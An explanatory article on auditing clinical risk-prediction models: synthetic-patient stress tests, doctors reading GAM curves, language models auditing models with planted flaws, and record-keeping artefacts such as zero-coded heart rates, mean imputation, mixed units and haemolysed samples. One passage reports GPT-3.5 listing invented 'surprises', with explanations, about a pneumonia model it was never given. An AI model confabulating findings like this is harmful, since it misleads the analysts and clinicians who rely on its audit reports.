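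Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, did this with models that use data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict death in hospital. They trained the models on 70% of 21,139 stays in MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston hospital. They mainly compared logistic regression with two LSTMs, neural networks that read measurements in time order. One, the channel-wise LSTM, processes each type of measurement separately before combining them.

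The team took five real patients who had survived and had healthy readings throughout, then moved one or more vital signs into a critical range for the whole 48 hours and left everything else unchanged. This produced most of the 177,507 test cases: 126,950 with six altered vital signs, 42,500 with two and 7,075 with one. The cases with one altered sign amount to individual conditional expectation curves for five healthy people. A case counted as "recognised" if the model's predicted risk exceeded its alert threshold of around 22%.

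| Model | One vital sign critical | Several vital signs critical | Gradually worsening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% | 4 of 12 |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% | 8 of 12 |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% | 4 of 12 |

The LSTM leads in the last column partly because the team used it to create those 12 cases. They repeatedly altered a healthy record in whichever direction most increased the LSTM's error, which for a survivor means a higher predicted risk of death.

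Many of the failures were flat curves rather than bends. For example, the channel-wise LSTM predicted a risk of only 1% to 8% for patients with a body temperature below 34°C. Logistic regression, however, wrongly predicted a lower risk than for the healthy starting patient in every case where all six vital signs were critically high. Thirteen of its 17 measurements had negative weights, so making several of them worse at once could lower the predicted risk.

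The clearest bends appeared on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates eye opening from 1 to 4, speech from 1 to 5 and movement from 1 to 6, with lower scores for deeper unconsciousness. The LSTM's predicted risk dropped for the worst scores, 1 and 2. Among patients with a speech score of 5, it gave a much higher chance of survival to one who scored 1 for both eyes and movement than to one who scored 2 for both. The channel-wise LSTM gave a patient with normal eye and speech scores a risk of 58% when the movement score was 3, but only 1% when it was 1. Logistic regression's predictions were sensible, with a risk of at least 30% for every severe case.

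One objection is that some of these patients could not exist. A speech score of 5 means the person is talking normally and knows where they are. Someone who did that without opening their eyes or moving at all would be very unusual, and probably wouldn't have a severe brain injury. Similarly, a person who breathed at a critical rate for two days would be very unlikely to keep perfect oxygen levels, heart rate and blood pressure. The model has to extrapolate for such patients, and nobody knows how many of them would die. Pias and colleagues labelled nearly all the cases from published normal ranges, and their two doctors reviewed only 18.

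Their own figures support the objection. They measured the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the values in one dataset would have to move to match those in another. The distance from the training data was 33.4 for the cases with several altered vital signs, compared with 12.4 for ordinary test patients. They accept that this shift makes poor performance "somewhat expected", but argue that such performance is still unacceptable because these conditions could occur in real life.

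The objection weakens the percentages more than the method. A figure such as 37.7% depends on which odd cases the program happened to generate, so it is a poor estimate of how many critically ill people a hospital would miss. Made-up patients are still useful for finding parts of the model to investigate. When one produces a strange prediction, the analyst can search the training data for similar real patients. If there are many, the model has learned the bend from data. If there are none, the model is extrapolating, and the practical question is whether it should give a prediction there at all.

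Starting from more realistic patients also helps. To test a model of five-year breast cancer survival, Pias and colleagues took all 24,875 patients in their validation data and changed only the tumour grade. Among those who had died, the model raised an alert for 65.8% with the grade set to 3 but for only 63.9% with it set to 4, the most aggressive. They suggest that this small reversal may occur because the data contain far fewer grade 4 tumours (3,002) than grade 3 tumours (81,749).

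An analyst looking for bends should also score each case against its slightly less ill neighbour, not just against a threshold. If the predicted risk climbs to 60% and then falls to 30% as a patient gets worse, it stays above a 22% threshold throughout and counts as a success. Comparing neighbouring cases would show the fall.

### Doctors reading the curves

Neither method can show whether a bend is medically surprising. Judging that takes medical knowledge, so the usual proposal is to show the curves to doctors.

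*An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) tested how well this works with 12 doctors from a German university hospital. The model, a GA2M (a GAM with added terms for pairs of inputs), predicted death in hospital from MIMIC-III data. After a ten-minute video, each doctor studied eight of its 68 graphs, of which the researchers had chosen four that agreed with medical knowledge and four that went against it.

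The doctors could read the graphs. They looked up values correctly 91% of the time and correctly answered 83% of 360 yes-or-no questions about the shapes, where guessing would give about 50%. Specialists scored 89% and doctors still in training 78%. One question tested whether they could recognise a bend by asking if a breathing rate of 35 carried a lower risk than a rate of 30. The doctors did about as well on graphs that contradicted medical knowledge as on the others. The median doctor felt "certain" of having understood a graph, but some of that confidence was misplaced, since 17% of the yes-or-no answers were wrong.

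The doctors disagreed about which graphs they would keep in the model. Their agreement was 0.01 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement because the question left a lot to the doctors' judgment. Some doctors kept nearly every graph and planned to treat the predictions with caution, while others kept only the graphs that matched their own knowledge.

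The design may have made this worse. To keep the task simple, the researchers left out the histograms of patients and the confidence intervals. Without them, a doctor cannot tell whether a sharp drop is based on 2,000 patients or five, and might reasonably ignore the drop or reject the whole graph. The doctors complained most often about weak signals in the two-input graphs and about risks that fluctuated with small changes in the input. They also mentioned bins too narrow to see and odd behaviour at very high or low values. An analyst can fix much of this before the meeting by using fewer bins, removing impossible values and showing how many patients lie under each part of the curve.

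The study does not show how many unexpected bends doctors would find by themselves, because the researchers picked the graphs. Even picking them was hard, and the researchers had to settle on a working rule that a graph counted as going against medical knowledge if it clearly contradicted that knowledge in a relevant range. It might be more useful to ask doctors, before they see the curve, which way they expect the risk to go. Their answers would provide the list of expected directions that the statistical search needs, and each doctor would not have to invent a standard for rejecting graphs.

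Reviewing graphs by hand also limits how many inputs a model can have. Hegselmann and colleagues cut the inputs from 714 to 34 so that people could review the graphs, and the AUC fell from 0.872 to 0.850. With all 714, there would have been more than 250,000 possible pairs of inputs.

### Language models as auditors

A language model can compare each of hundreds of curves with what the medical literature would predict. Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) proposed using GPT-4 this way in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*. They wrote each curve of a pneumonia model as a text list of intervals with their log-odds, and gave GPT-4 one list at a time with instructions to report anything abnormal. GPT-4 then combined its notes into a ranking of surprises for the whole model.

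The ranking included the falls in risk at very high creatinine, sodium and heart rate, all of which are worth investigating. It also included a false alarm. GPT-4 flagged as surprising that risk fell as systolic blood pressure rose, although in pneumonia the danger is low blood pressure. One report about albumin was too vague to check. It described risk rising up to about 2.1 g/dL, which could have meant an effect of missing values stored as zero, a jump at 1.5 or a gradual rise after that.

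When asked about an 82-year-old, GPT-4 converted the age curve's contribution of 0.29 directly to a probability and gave a 57.2% risk of death. The paper accepts this as correct, but 0.29 is only what age adds to the patient's total log-odds. Adding it to the log-odds for an average risk of 11% gives a risk of about 14%.

Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, followed up by counting how often GPT-4 read graphs correctly. It recognised 11 of 12 monotone graphs but also called 9 of 50 non-monotone ones monotone, mostly where the bend was slight. It found the largest jump in 27 of 31 graphs. To check that GPT-4 was reading the graphs and not repeating information from its training data, the researchers swapped the values for men and women in a model of survival on the Titanic. GPT-4 described the swapped version correctly and called it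 counterintuitive. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was much less reliable. In the 2023 paper, GPT-3.5 had listed five "surprises" about pneumonia patients, with explanations, though the researchers had given it no model.

Neither paper used a model with known faults, so neither could measure how many faults GPT-4 missed. In November 2026, Liu and Yang tested a much more capable model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, first on neural networks trained on simulated patients. With a calculation tool, it found the planted relationship in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without such a relationship. It did equally well whether it could see the network's weights or only request its predictions, which matters for hospitals that buy a model without access to its weights.

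Their next study used real patients. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, took the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 people in 36 countries, and trained models on the patients who joined before April 1995. There were four kinds of model (logistic regression, EBM, boosted trees and a neural network) for each of two outcomes, death and death or dependency at six months. This gave eight clean models. The researchers then made three flawed copies of each, with one planted flaw per copy:

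- In eight copies, the log-odds were 1.0 too low for a subgroup, such as women with a certain loss of vision.
- In eight, the effect of an established risk factor, such as age, was reversed.
- In eight, the log-odds jumped up or down by 1.0 at an arbitrary point. One copy, for example, had a sudden fall in risk above age 78.

GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, without knowing which had flaws. It could only send in made-up patients and get predictions back, so its method was a more flexible version of the tests Pias and colleagues ran with made-up patients. A typical run took 16 minutes.

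It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the eight reversed effects. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result amounts to 23 of 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw was at the top of the list of problems.

The rest of the list was less useful. The runs produced 1,132 reports of problems, of which a program could check 1,089 against the model. Liu and Yang had decided in advance that a reported step, for example, must change the average prediction by at least 0.25 in log-odds to pass. They expected about 10% of reports to fail, and 60% did. When they looked at the 655 failures afterwards, they sorted them as follows:

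| Failed reports | Number |
|---|---|
| Present in the model, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 |
| Not found in the model | 164 |

So most of the failed reports described real features too small to matter much, and about 15% of all checkable reports had no visible basis. The number of reports depended heavily on the kind of model. GPT-6 Astra made 1.5 reports per run for logistic regression and 22.5 for EBMs, because an EBM's curves consist of steps and it reported many of those steps.

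The top of the list was much less reliable on models with no planted flaw. On these clean models, 21 of 24 runs still reported at least one problem, and the first one listed passed the check in only 6 runs. An analyst with a real model doesn't know whether it has a flaw, so every report needs checking. This takes little effort, since a program can do it using only queries to the model.

A script written for the purpose did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra. The script searched for subgroups with unusual predictions, checked the direction of each established risk factor and looked for the largest step in each partial dependence curve. It found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed. Liu and Yang acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. They wrote the script knowing what kinds of flaw to look for, gave it a list of established risk factors and had it measure effects the same way as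 the check. GPT-6 Astra had to supply the medical knowledge itself, but its prompt also named the three kinds of problem, so the study doesn't show what it would find without that guidance.

The script is the natural place to start when auditing a model now, because it is repeatable and its false alarms are easier to control. A language model is worth adding to look for faults that nobody thought to put in the script, provided that a program checks its output.

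### How many surprises hold up in new patients

A bend can be present in the model without reflecting anything real about patients. Liu and Yang also tested this by asking GPT-6 Astra to list every relationship in the clean models that a doctor would not expect, including single-input effects, thresholds and interactions between two inputs. After removing duplicates and relationships that were already established, they had 601.

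They then tested each one on patients who joined the trial from April 1995 onwards, whose data had not been used to train the models. A relationship "held" if, after adjustment for all 25 inputs, it had the predicted direction and its 95% interval excluded zero. For comparison, they ran the same test on random pairs of inputs, on the strongest interactions in the models and on the strongest associations that a regression scan found in the training data. They also repeated the comparison using only the relationships that had passed the same test in the training data.

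| Source of the relationships | Held in later patients | Held, of those that first passed in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68 of 601 (11%) | 34 of 103 (33%) |
| Regression scan | 28 of 101 (28%) | 25 of 82 (30%) |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 35 of 348 (10%) | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| Random pairs | 20 of 348 (6%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |

The scan's 28% makes it look better than it is, because its list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. The last column is a fairer comparison, and it shows the language model and the scan about equal. They mostly found the same relationships. Of the 19 distinct relationships from GPT-6 Astra that passed both tests, 16 were also on the scan's list. GPT-6 Astra's own estimates only weakly predicted which relationships would hold (AUC 0.66).

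GPT-6 Astra also wrote a formula to imitate each model. On average, these formulas reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds, so misreading the models was not the main problem. The models performed respectably, with AUCs of about 0.79, and had learned the established risk factors correctly. All 17 established relationships in the comparison held in later patients, but much of what the models had learned beyond these was noise.

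The true share of real relationships is probably higher than 11%, since a weak effect can easily miss significance in 7,578 patients. The figure also comes from one trial, and from a prompt that asked for every unexpected relationship, which encourages long lists. A large bend based on hundreds of deaths should be more likely to reappear than the average item on such a list. Still, someone who finds a surprising pattern in an accurate model should start by assuming that it will probably not reappear.

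It makes sense to test a strange bend on patients who were not used to fit the model before asking a doctor what could explain it. The test is quicker and will remove many of the candidates, whereas a plausible explanation is easy to find for almost any shape, as GPT-3.5 showed by explaining curves that did not exist. Bends that pass the test still need explaining. The later stroke patients were in the same trial as the earlier ones and probably received similar care, so a pattern produced by treatment could pass as easily as one produced by physiology.

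## Missing values, default codes and measurement errors

A bend caused by record-keeping can easily reappear in new patients' data, because a hospital that stores a value oddly one year will probably do so the next. To find such a bend, an analyst has to look at the stored values and work out how they got there.

### Normal heart rates stored as zero

In the pneumonia data, the zeros that stand for normal or missing heart rates make up 91% of the values. Caruana and colleagues came across this in 2015 because the heart-rate curve looked strange, and Chen and colleagues later worked out what the coding does to an EBM:

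| Stored heart rate | Share of patients | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | -0.04 |
| 38 to 125 | none | +0.22 |
| Very low or very high | 9% | about +0.4 on average |

The last figure follows from the other two because the software centres each curve so that its average over all patients is zero. If 91% of patients are at -0.04, the other 9% must average about +0.4. Centring also puts the healthy group close to zero, because that group makes up most of the average.

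So the model adds risk for a normal heart rate. Suppose a patient has a heart rate of 80, but the hospital stores it as zero and the model predicts a risk of 10%. If a nurse enters the true value, the log-odds rise by 0.26 and the predicted risk becomes 12.6%. Other kinds of model would probably make a similar mistake, because most of them interpolate across a gap in the data from the extremes on either side. Chen and colleagues mention one possible exception, a Bayesian model with a strong prior, which might stay closer to a lower baseline risk where it has no data.

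The test patients had the same coding, so the fault did not lower the measured accuracy, and earlier users of the data had not noticed it. The predictions stay accurate at any hospital that stores normal heart rates as zero, but go wrong at a hospital whose monitors send the real rates to the model.

Chen and colleagues edited the curve by hand, lowering the risk for heart rates from 38 to 125 to about the level at zero. This has much the same effect as giving the 91% of patients recorded as zero random heart rates in that range and retraining the model. The repair assumes that the zeros stand for normal rates, but some of these patients may have gone unmeasured for another reason. It also gives a rate of 120 the same risk as a rate of 70, and nothing in the data could separate the two.

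Blood urea nitrogen and breathing rate have the same zero code. The urea nitrogen curve still looks natural because healthy values are low, close to the zeros. A reader who checked only the odd-looking curves would miss the zero code in urea nitrogen.

### Missing lung tests filled in with the average

The second case comes from MIMIC-II, an older version of the MIMIC-III intensive care database. The P/F ratio is the pressure of oxygen in the arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, and a low ratio means the lungs are working badly. As expected, the EBM's predicted risk of death was higher at low ratios than at high ones, but it dipped sharply at a ratio of about 323.

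The ratio was missing for 60% of the patients. Doctors can pinch a fingertip and watch how fast the colour returns, and if it returns quickly they often don't measure the ratio. Whoever prepared the data had imputed the missing values, filling each gap with the mean of the recorded ratios, 323.6. This put a large group of fairly healthy patients in the middle of a range where the measured patients were quite ill.

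Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose 60 patients with a filled-in ratio have a 5% risk of death, and one patient whose measured ratio really is 323 has a 15% risk. All 61 have the same value, so the curve can give them only one figure:

(60 × 5% + 1 × 15%) / 61 = 5.2%

The predicted risk of 5.2% is nearly right for the 60 patients but only about a third of the true risk for the other patient. More data of the same kind won't help, because the proportions stay the same. Comparing predicted with observed deaths at this value won't reveal the problem either, since both are 5.2%. The other patient's remaining measurements may raise the total, but they have to offset a P/F contribution that is about 1.2 too low in log-odds.

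Editing the curve cannot fix this. In the heart-rate model, the zeros and the normal range are at different points on the horizontal axis, so the analyst can change the risk for one without changing it for the other. Here the two groups are at the same point. Raising the dip to 15% would triple the predicted risk of the 60 healthier patients, while leaving it alone would keep the sick patient's at 5.2%. The analyst has to go back to the data, code missing ratios with a value that no real ratio can take, such as -1, and refit the model. If only the filled-in file survives, the analyst may still be able to find the imputed rows, since few real measurements will equal the mean to several decimal places.

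Ratios of around 1,000, which Chen and colleagues treat as a sign of good lungs, are probably errors too. A healthy person breathing ordinary air has an arterial oxygen pressure of about 95 mmHg, which gives a ratio of about 450 (95 / 0.21). Even on pure oxygen at normal air pressure, the ratio cannot go much above 650. Patients with values near 1,000 were perhaps on extra oxygen while the record gave the figure for room air. This does not affect the explanation of the dip, but the right-hand end of the curve also needs checking.

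### Detecting the spikes automatically

A dip like this is easy to see on one graph and easy to miss among a hundred. Chen and colleagues wrote a detector for it. Filling gaps with the mean leaves the mean where it was, so the program can go straight to the bin that contains it. (The same is true of the median.) It then measures how sharply the curve turns in that bin, using the second difference. For bins of equal width this is proportional to

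height of left neighbour + height of right neighbour - 2 × height of the bin

The result is zero for a steady slope with heights of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28, but 1.38 if the middle bin drops to -0.40. An outlier-detection method called an isolation forest then picks out the most extreme bins, about 5% of them, and the program flags an input if the bin containing that input's mean is among them.

On MIMIC-II, the method flagged 4 of the 13 numerical inputs. One was heart rate, where the spike was too small for the researchers to notice by eye. It flagged none of the inputs with complete data. Because the method always marks about 5% of bins, chance alone would flag 0.65 of 13 inputs on average, so most of the four are probably real.

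Anyone who codes the detector should rescale the inputs first, because the full formula divides by bin widths and the paper describes a single search over the bins of all inputs. Converting creatinine from mg/dL to µmol/L multiplies every width by 88 and shrinks the second differences by a factor of nearly 8,000, which could hide a spike. The detector also does not detect missing values filled with anything other than the mean or median, such as a default temperature of 37.0°C.

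### More advanced imputation can make it worse

Missing values can be filled with estimates tailored to each patient, which may be more accurate than the mean. MissForest uses a random forest to predict each missing value from the patient's other measurements, and repeats this until the estimates stabilise. K-nearest-neighbour (KNN) imputation uses the average value among the most similar patients.

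Chen and colleagues tried both methods on the P/F ratio. The patients with missing ratios mostly had good lungs, so their imputed values should have been high, but both methods gave low ones. This is probably because the methods learn from patients with a recorded ratio, who were the ones doctors worried about. The curve, which had dipped only at 323, was now too low from 0 to about 800. This error affected more of the sick patients and left no obvious spike to detect. On the urea curve, the same methods produced many small spikes. A smooth spline would remove those spikes but not the broad error in the P/F curve.

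Predictive accuracy is a poor guide to which imputation method is safest when explaining a model. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (2024) compares the SHAP values of models trained on imputed data with those of models trained on the complete data. The imputation method that gave the best predictions did not always best preserve the explanations.

If there is a record of which values were imputed, the analyst can check the effect of imputation by adding a large number to each of them, such as the highest recorded value plus one. For example, if the highest recorded P/F ratio is 1,200, an imputed value of 300 becomes 1,501. The EBM then fits one section of the curve to patients with measured values and another to those with imputed values. The analyst subtracts 1,201 from the shifted values to plot both sections on the same axis. If the two curves lie close together,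 the imputation has done little harm. For the P/F ratio with MissForest, the curve for patients with imputed values was far below the curve for those with measured values.

### Giving missing values their own term

An analyst can also code missing values instead of guessing them. A code of -1 works in an EBM because a tree can cut between -1 and the lowest real value, which gives missing values their own score. Logistic regression would fit -1 on the same straight line as the real values, which would distort the slope. The analyst therefore adds a missingness indicator, an extra input that is 1 if the value is missing and 0 otherwise.

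Chen and colleagues also use the score to test whether values are missing purely by chance. If they are, patients with missing values should have average risk and a score near zero. The test divides the score by its standard error and looks up the p-value. They tried it on data from which they had deleted ages, either at random or depending on the patient's other values. It detected the non-random deletions about 90% of the time, while Little's test, the standard method, detected them every time. Little's test is therefore better for checking whether values are missing at random, but the EBM score is more useful for judging a risk curve because it shows whether patients with missing values do better or worse than average.

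An analyst can investigate why values are missing by training a second model to predict which ones are. In MIMIC-II, such a model predicted missing sodium values almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.98. The main predictor was whether bilirubin was also missing. The larger of two common blood panels includes both tests, so any patient with a bilirubin result also has a sodium result. Urea was more often missing in patients with a normal temperature, presumably because doctors saw less need for a blood test.

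McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values*, extend the idea with a model called M-GAM. Each input has its usual curve plus a separate score for each reason a value can be missing. A missing value can also change the curves of other inputs. If creatinine is missing, for example, the urea nitrogen curve might become steeper to compensate. With one reason per input, 46 inputs would become 2,162 terms (inputs, indicators and combinations), so the program adds a fixed penalty for every non-zero coefficient and drops most of the terms.

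An M-GAM with only 20 non-zero coefficients was more accurate than several far more complicated models on loan repayment data. On the four main datasets, three of them medical, no other method did much better than M-GAM. M-GAM had a clear lead when the researchers deleted extra values in a way that depended on the outcome, but the method is designed for that situation.

McTavish and colleagues also prove that even perfect imputation can lose information. Their proof uses an outcome that depends on two coin flips, x1 and x2. The outcome is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise, except that chance reverses it in, say, 20% of cases. x1 is missing when the final outcome is 1 and present when it is 0, except in, say, 10% of cases. Someone who knows the exact values of x1 and x2 can predict the outcome correctly 80% of the time, while someone who knows only whether x1 is missing can do so 90% of the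 time.

Suppose a blood test is missing because the patient died before anyone could take the sample. An indicator for the missing test would then predict death very well in old records but be useless for a patient who has just arrived. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) cites earlier warnings about using indicators when missingness depends on the outcome. Its model predicts hospital admission and treats "missing" as a third category beside "healthy" and "unhealthy", because the researchers expected missingness to depend on the biomarkers and not on later admission. They had to drop one indicator because cholesterol and triglycerides come from the same blood test, and every patient missing triglycerides was also missing cholesterol.

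*Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) found that, for bloodstream infections from central lines, indicators that mark values as missing generally gave better predictions than imputation methods. The paper adds that using these indicators assumes the reasons for missing values stay the same. A doctor's decision to order a test can itself predict the outcome, so a new policy on ordering tests could suddenly make the indicator misleading.

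Values missing for different reasons need different codes. In US records of births in 2013, some parents had declined to give information, while about 10% of records came from areas whose older birth certificate did not include the question. Chen and colleagues found that infants had a clearly raised risk of death if their mothers had left out their smoking history, but a slightly below-average risk if their mothers had not been asked. A single "missing" code would have combined the two groups, in proportions that changed each year as more areas adopted the new certificate.

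### Detection limits, top-coded ages and mixed units

Some values look complete but have lost information on the way into the database. A laboratory that cannot measure below 0.01 reports "<0.01" as text. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*, a study of 6.34 billion laboratory records from people with cancer, used only records with a numeric value. That filter is reasonable for checking units, but in a risk model it could turn the lowest results into missing values. If a later step fills them with the mean, the patients with the lowest levels end up in the middle of the curve, just as with the P/F ratio. When a meter shows "HI" for an extreme glucose level, the same steps would move some of the sickest patients to the middle and create a false peak there.

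Privacy rules can have a similar effect on age. In MIMIC-III, patients over 89 have a date of birth exactly 300 years before their first admission, according to the MIMIC documentation. PhysioNet, which distributes the data, warns that they appear to be over 300 years old. These ages are easy to spot on a histogram, but a careless correction can do more damage than the original code. If one script deletes ages above 120 as impossible and another fills the gaps with an average age of, say, 62, the risk curve will spike at 62 because the patients over 89 have been assigned that age.

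*ETL Process for persons over age 89*, a forum thread about preparing hospital data for research, describes a less visible method. One rule moves a patient's date of birth forward by a year whenever they would turn 90, so they stay 89. Because 89 is a plausible age, only the unusually large number of patients recorded at that age reveals the rule. The risk curve may jump at 89, and it cannot show the risk at any later age.

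Mixed units are more dangerous because they can produce a bend that looks like a treatment effect. *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD*, which describes an international dataset on chronic kidney disease, reports up to six units for creatinine in its sources, including mg/dL, mg/L and µmol/L. A healthy creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL is about 80 µmol/L. If 80 ends up in a column of mg/dL values, a range check will catch it. But the same result is also 9 mg/L, and a 9 in that column could pass the check because a patient with severe kidney failure might have a creatinine of 9 mg/dL. Suppose 20 patients who really have a creatinine of 9 mg/dL have a 30% risk of death, and 20 healthy people with mislabelled results have a 5% risk. The observed risk at 9 is then 17.5%, and very high creatinine can look safer than moderately high creatinine.

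When a unit was missing, the DISCOVER CKD team compared the distribution of the values with the distribution expected for each unit and chose the closest match. This is usually reasonable for a whole hospital, but it could select the wrong unit for a dialysis clinic, where creatinine values around 9 mg/dL may be genuine. The problem is also very common in large databases. *Harmonizing units and values of quantitative data elements* describes a US COVID-19 database with more than 3.1 billion records from 55 contributors, for which researchers had to convert units and fill in missing ones. *What Every Reader Should Know About Studies Using Electronic Health Record Data* points out that even a single health system may change its units over time.

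### Spoiled samples and faulty devices

A value can also be wrong before it reaches the computer. Red blood cells contain a lot of potassium, and if they burst while someone draws or transports the sample (haemolysis), the potassium leaks out and the result is too high. In *Hyperkalemia or Not?*, Stephan, Riede and colleagues (2024) looked at 2,440 emergency patients in Basel who had a potassium of at least 5.0 mmol/L and a repeat test on the same day. The repeat was normal in 864 of them (35%), and 597 of those 864 (69%) had haemolysis in the first sample.

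The median first reading was 5.4 in both the true and the false cases, so the value alone is rarely enough to tell them apart. But true cases went up to only 10.3 and false ones up to 29.9, so every reading above 10.3 was false. A potassium curve built from first readings could therefore fall at its right-hand end, because the most extreme results belong to people without high potassium. At lower levels, the false readings would flatten the curve. For example, if 65% of patients at some level have a true reading and a 20% risk of death, and the other 35% have a false one and a 5% risk, the observed risk is about 15%.

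The 35% estimate is probably too high for all raised readings, because doctors are more likely to repeat a test they distrust. Stephan and colleagues also point out that some first readings may have been correct, with potassium returning to normal before the second test.

Where the laboratory records haemolysis, an analyst can exclude the affected samples, but this may remove a lot of data. *Accuracy of Hemolyzed Potassium Levels in the Emergency Department* cites a study in which 32% of emergency samples had some haemolysis. *POCT errors can lead to false potassium results* (Buño and Oliver, 2021) explains that bedside blood gas analysers cannot detect haemolysis, and that haemolysis can make a dangerously low potassium look normal. This would raise the apparent risk in the healthy range. *LabWAS*, a genetic study of laboratory results, left out bedside tests where a laboratory version existed,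 partly because of errors of this kind and partly because hospitals use bedside tests mostly on very ill patients. Combining bedside and laboratory results therefore mixes two groups of patients as well as two instruments.

A faulty device can add a small error to thousands of people's results. In 2024, analysers in some laboratories in England gave slightly high results for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. The UK regulator, the MHRA, confirmed in *Trinity Biotech Premier Hb9210™ HbA1c Analyser* (2025) that people had been wrongly diagnosed with diabetes or pre-diabetes. At least 55,000 people needed new tests, according to the BBC's *Error leaves 55,000 diabetes patients needing new tests*, and some had taken medication they did not need. In a model trained on these records, the diabetes group would include healthy people, so diabetes would look less dangerous than it is.

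Although no single result looked wrong, Westgard QC's *Mass Diabetes Diagnoses in the UK* describes a spike in diagnoses around July and August 2024. When analysts separated the figures by hospital trust and instrument, the spike appeared with the Trinity Biotech analyser but not with a competing one. NHS England's *National Diabetes Audit (NDA) HbA1c Analyser Issue Detailed Analysis File* similarly compares practices that used an affected laboratory with a control group. Excluding results by date alone is less safe. South Tees Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust gives the affected period as 1 July to 22 November 2024 and blames a problem with the supply of calibration material, but the BBC reports that the regulator first heard of problems in April.

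Some errors cannot be detected from the values alone. In July 2026, Nova Biomedical began correcting a hospital glucose meter that could record a result under the previous patient's name, according to Newsroom America's *Nova Biomedical Issues Global Correction for StatStrip Glucose Hospital Meter* (2026). Each misfiled reading is a real glucose level from a different patient. Random swaps like these pull every part of a curve towards the average, so they are more likely to hide a bend than to create one.

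### Checks in order

The cheap checks come first, and an analyst should run them on the original data, before any imputation.

1. **Histogram.** Plot the patients under each curve in narrow bins. Look for gaps (heart rates from 38 to 125), impossible values (ages of 300) and a second hump at a multiple of the first, which suggests mixed units.
2. **Exact repeated values.** List the most common values of each input and the share of patients who have them. Rounding also produces repeats, such as a blood pressure of 120, so compare the death rate at the repeated value with the rates on either side. A large difference suggests that the value is a code or an imputed average.
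3. **Missingness by outcome.** Compare death rates between patients with and without a recorded value, separately for each known reason. If someone has already filled the gaps with the mean, the useful comparison is with patients whose measured value is close to the mean. Imputation creates a dip or a spike when those two groups differ.
4. **Units by site.** Compare the median and the histogram between hospitals, and then between devices and months. A ratio of 10 or 88 for creatinine points to units. A shift of a few per cent that starts on a particular date points to calibration, although a hospital may also have started to treat different patients.
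5. **Refit without the suspect rows.** Remove them, fit the model again and see whether the bend remains. Removing any large group changes a noisy curve, so do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen rows for comparison. If the bend disappears only when the suspect rows go, they probably caused it. The refitted model is only a test and should not replace the original: without the 60% of patients who had no P/F ratio, for instance, it would know only the patients whose lungs worried a doctor.

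## Treatment that makes sicker patients look safer

Accurate records can still produce an unexpected bend, because doctors give more treatment to patients with worse results. The asthma finding is an example where the variable has only two values. With a laboratory value such as creatinine, the share of patients treated changes all along the curve, and simple algebra shows where the observed risk will start to fall.

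### When observed risk falls

Let r(x) be the underlying risk of death at value x, p(x) the share of patients with that value who get the treatment, and e the share of the risk that the treatment removes. Untreated patients have a risk of r(x), and treated patients have a risk of r(x) × (1 - e). Averaging over both groups gives the observed risk:

R(x) = (1 - p(x)) × r(x) + p(x) × r(x) × (1 - e) = r(x) × (1 - e × p(x))

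By the product rule, the slope of this curve is

R' = r' × (1 - e × p) - r × e × p'

where a prime marks the rate of change as x increases. The slope is negative when

r'/r < e × p' / (1 - e × p)

The left side is the proportional growth in underlying risk, and the right side is the proportional reduction from treating more patients as x increases. Observed risk falls wherever the reduction is larger than the growth.

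Here is an invented example in which treatment removes 60% of the risk (e = 0.6):

| Level of the measurement | Underlying risk | Share treated | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 18.8% |
| 3 | 30% | 50% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 40% | 90% | 18.4% |

Patients at level 4 are the sickest, but they appear safer than patients at levels 2 and 3. Any accurate model will learn this pattern. If we add a fifth level with an underlying risk of 50%, where doctors still treat 90% of patients, the observed risk goes back up to 23.0%, because p has stopped rising and the right side of the inequality is zero. If a real curve keeps falling where the treatment rate has levelled off, more frequent treatment can't explain that part of the fall. Either the treatment works better in sicker patients, or the fall has another cause.

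The treatment also has to be strong. With the treatment rates in the table, risk falls between levels 3 and 4 only if e is above 48%. Nobody can observe the underlying risk in real data, but the formula still gives a minimum for e. Suppose the underlying risk does not fall between two values, and let q be the observed risk at the second value divided by the observed risk at the first. Then

e ≥ (1 - q) / (p2 - q × p1)

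where p1 and p2 are the treatment rates at the two values. Between levels 3 and 4, q is 18.4/21.0, or 0.876, so the treatment must remove at least 27% of the risk. If trials show that it removes only 10%, it cannot account for the fall by itself.

The formula assumes that e is the same for everyone and that doctors decide whom to treat based on x alone. In practice, doctors also look at the patient, and among people with the same creatinine they tend to treat the ones who seem sicker.

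### Strict and loose thresholds

Suppose doctors in the same example treat everyone at level 3 or above and nobody below it. The observed risks are then 10%, 20%, 12% and 16%. Risk drops suddenly at the threshold and then climbs again. If doctors use the threshold only as a rough guide, the share of patients treated rises gradually, and the sudden drop becomes a smoother peak like the one in the table.

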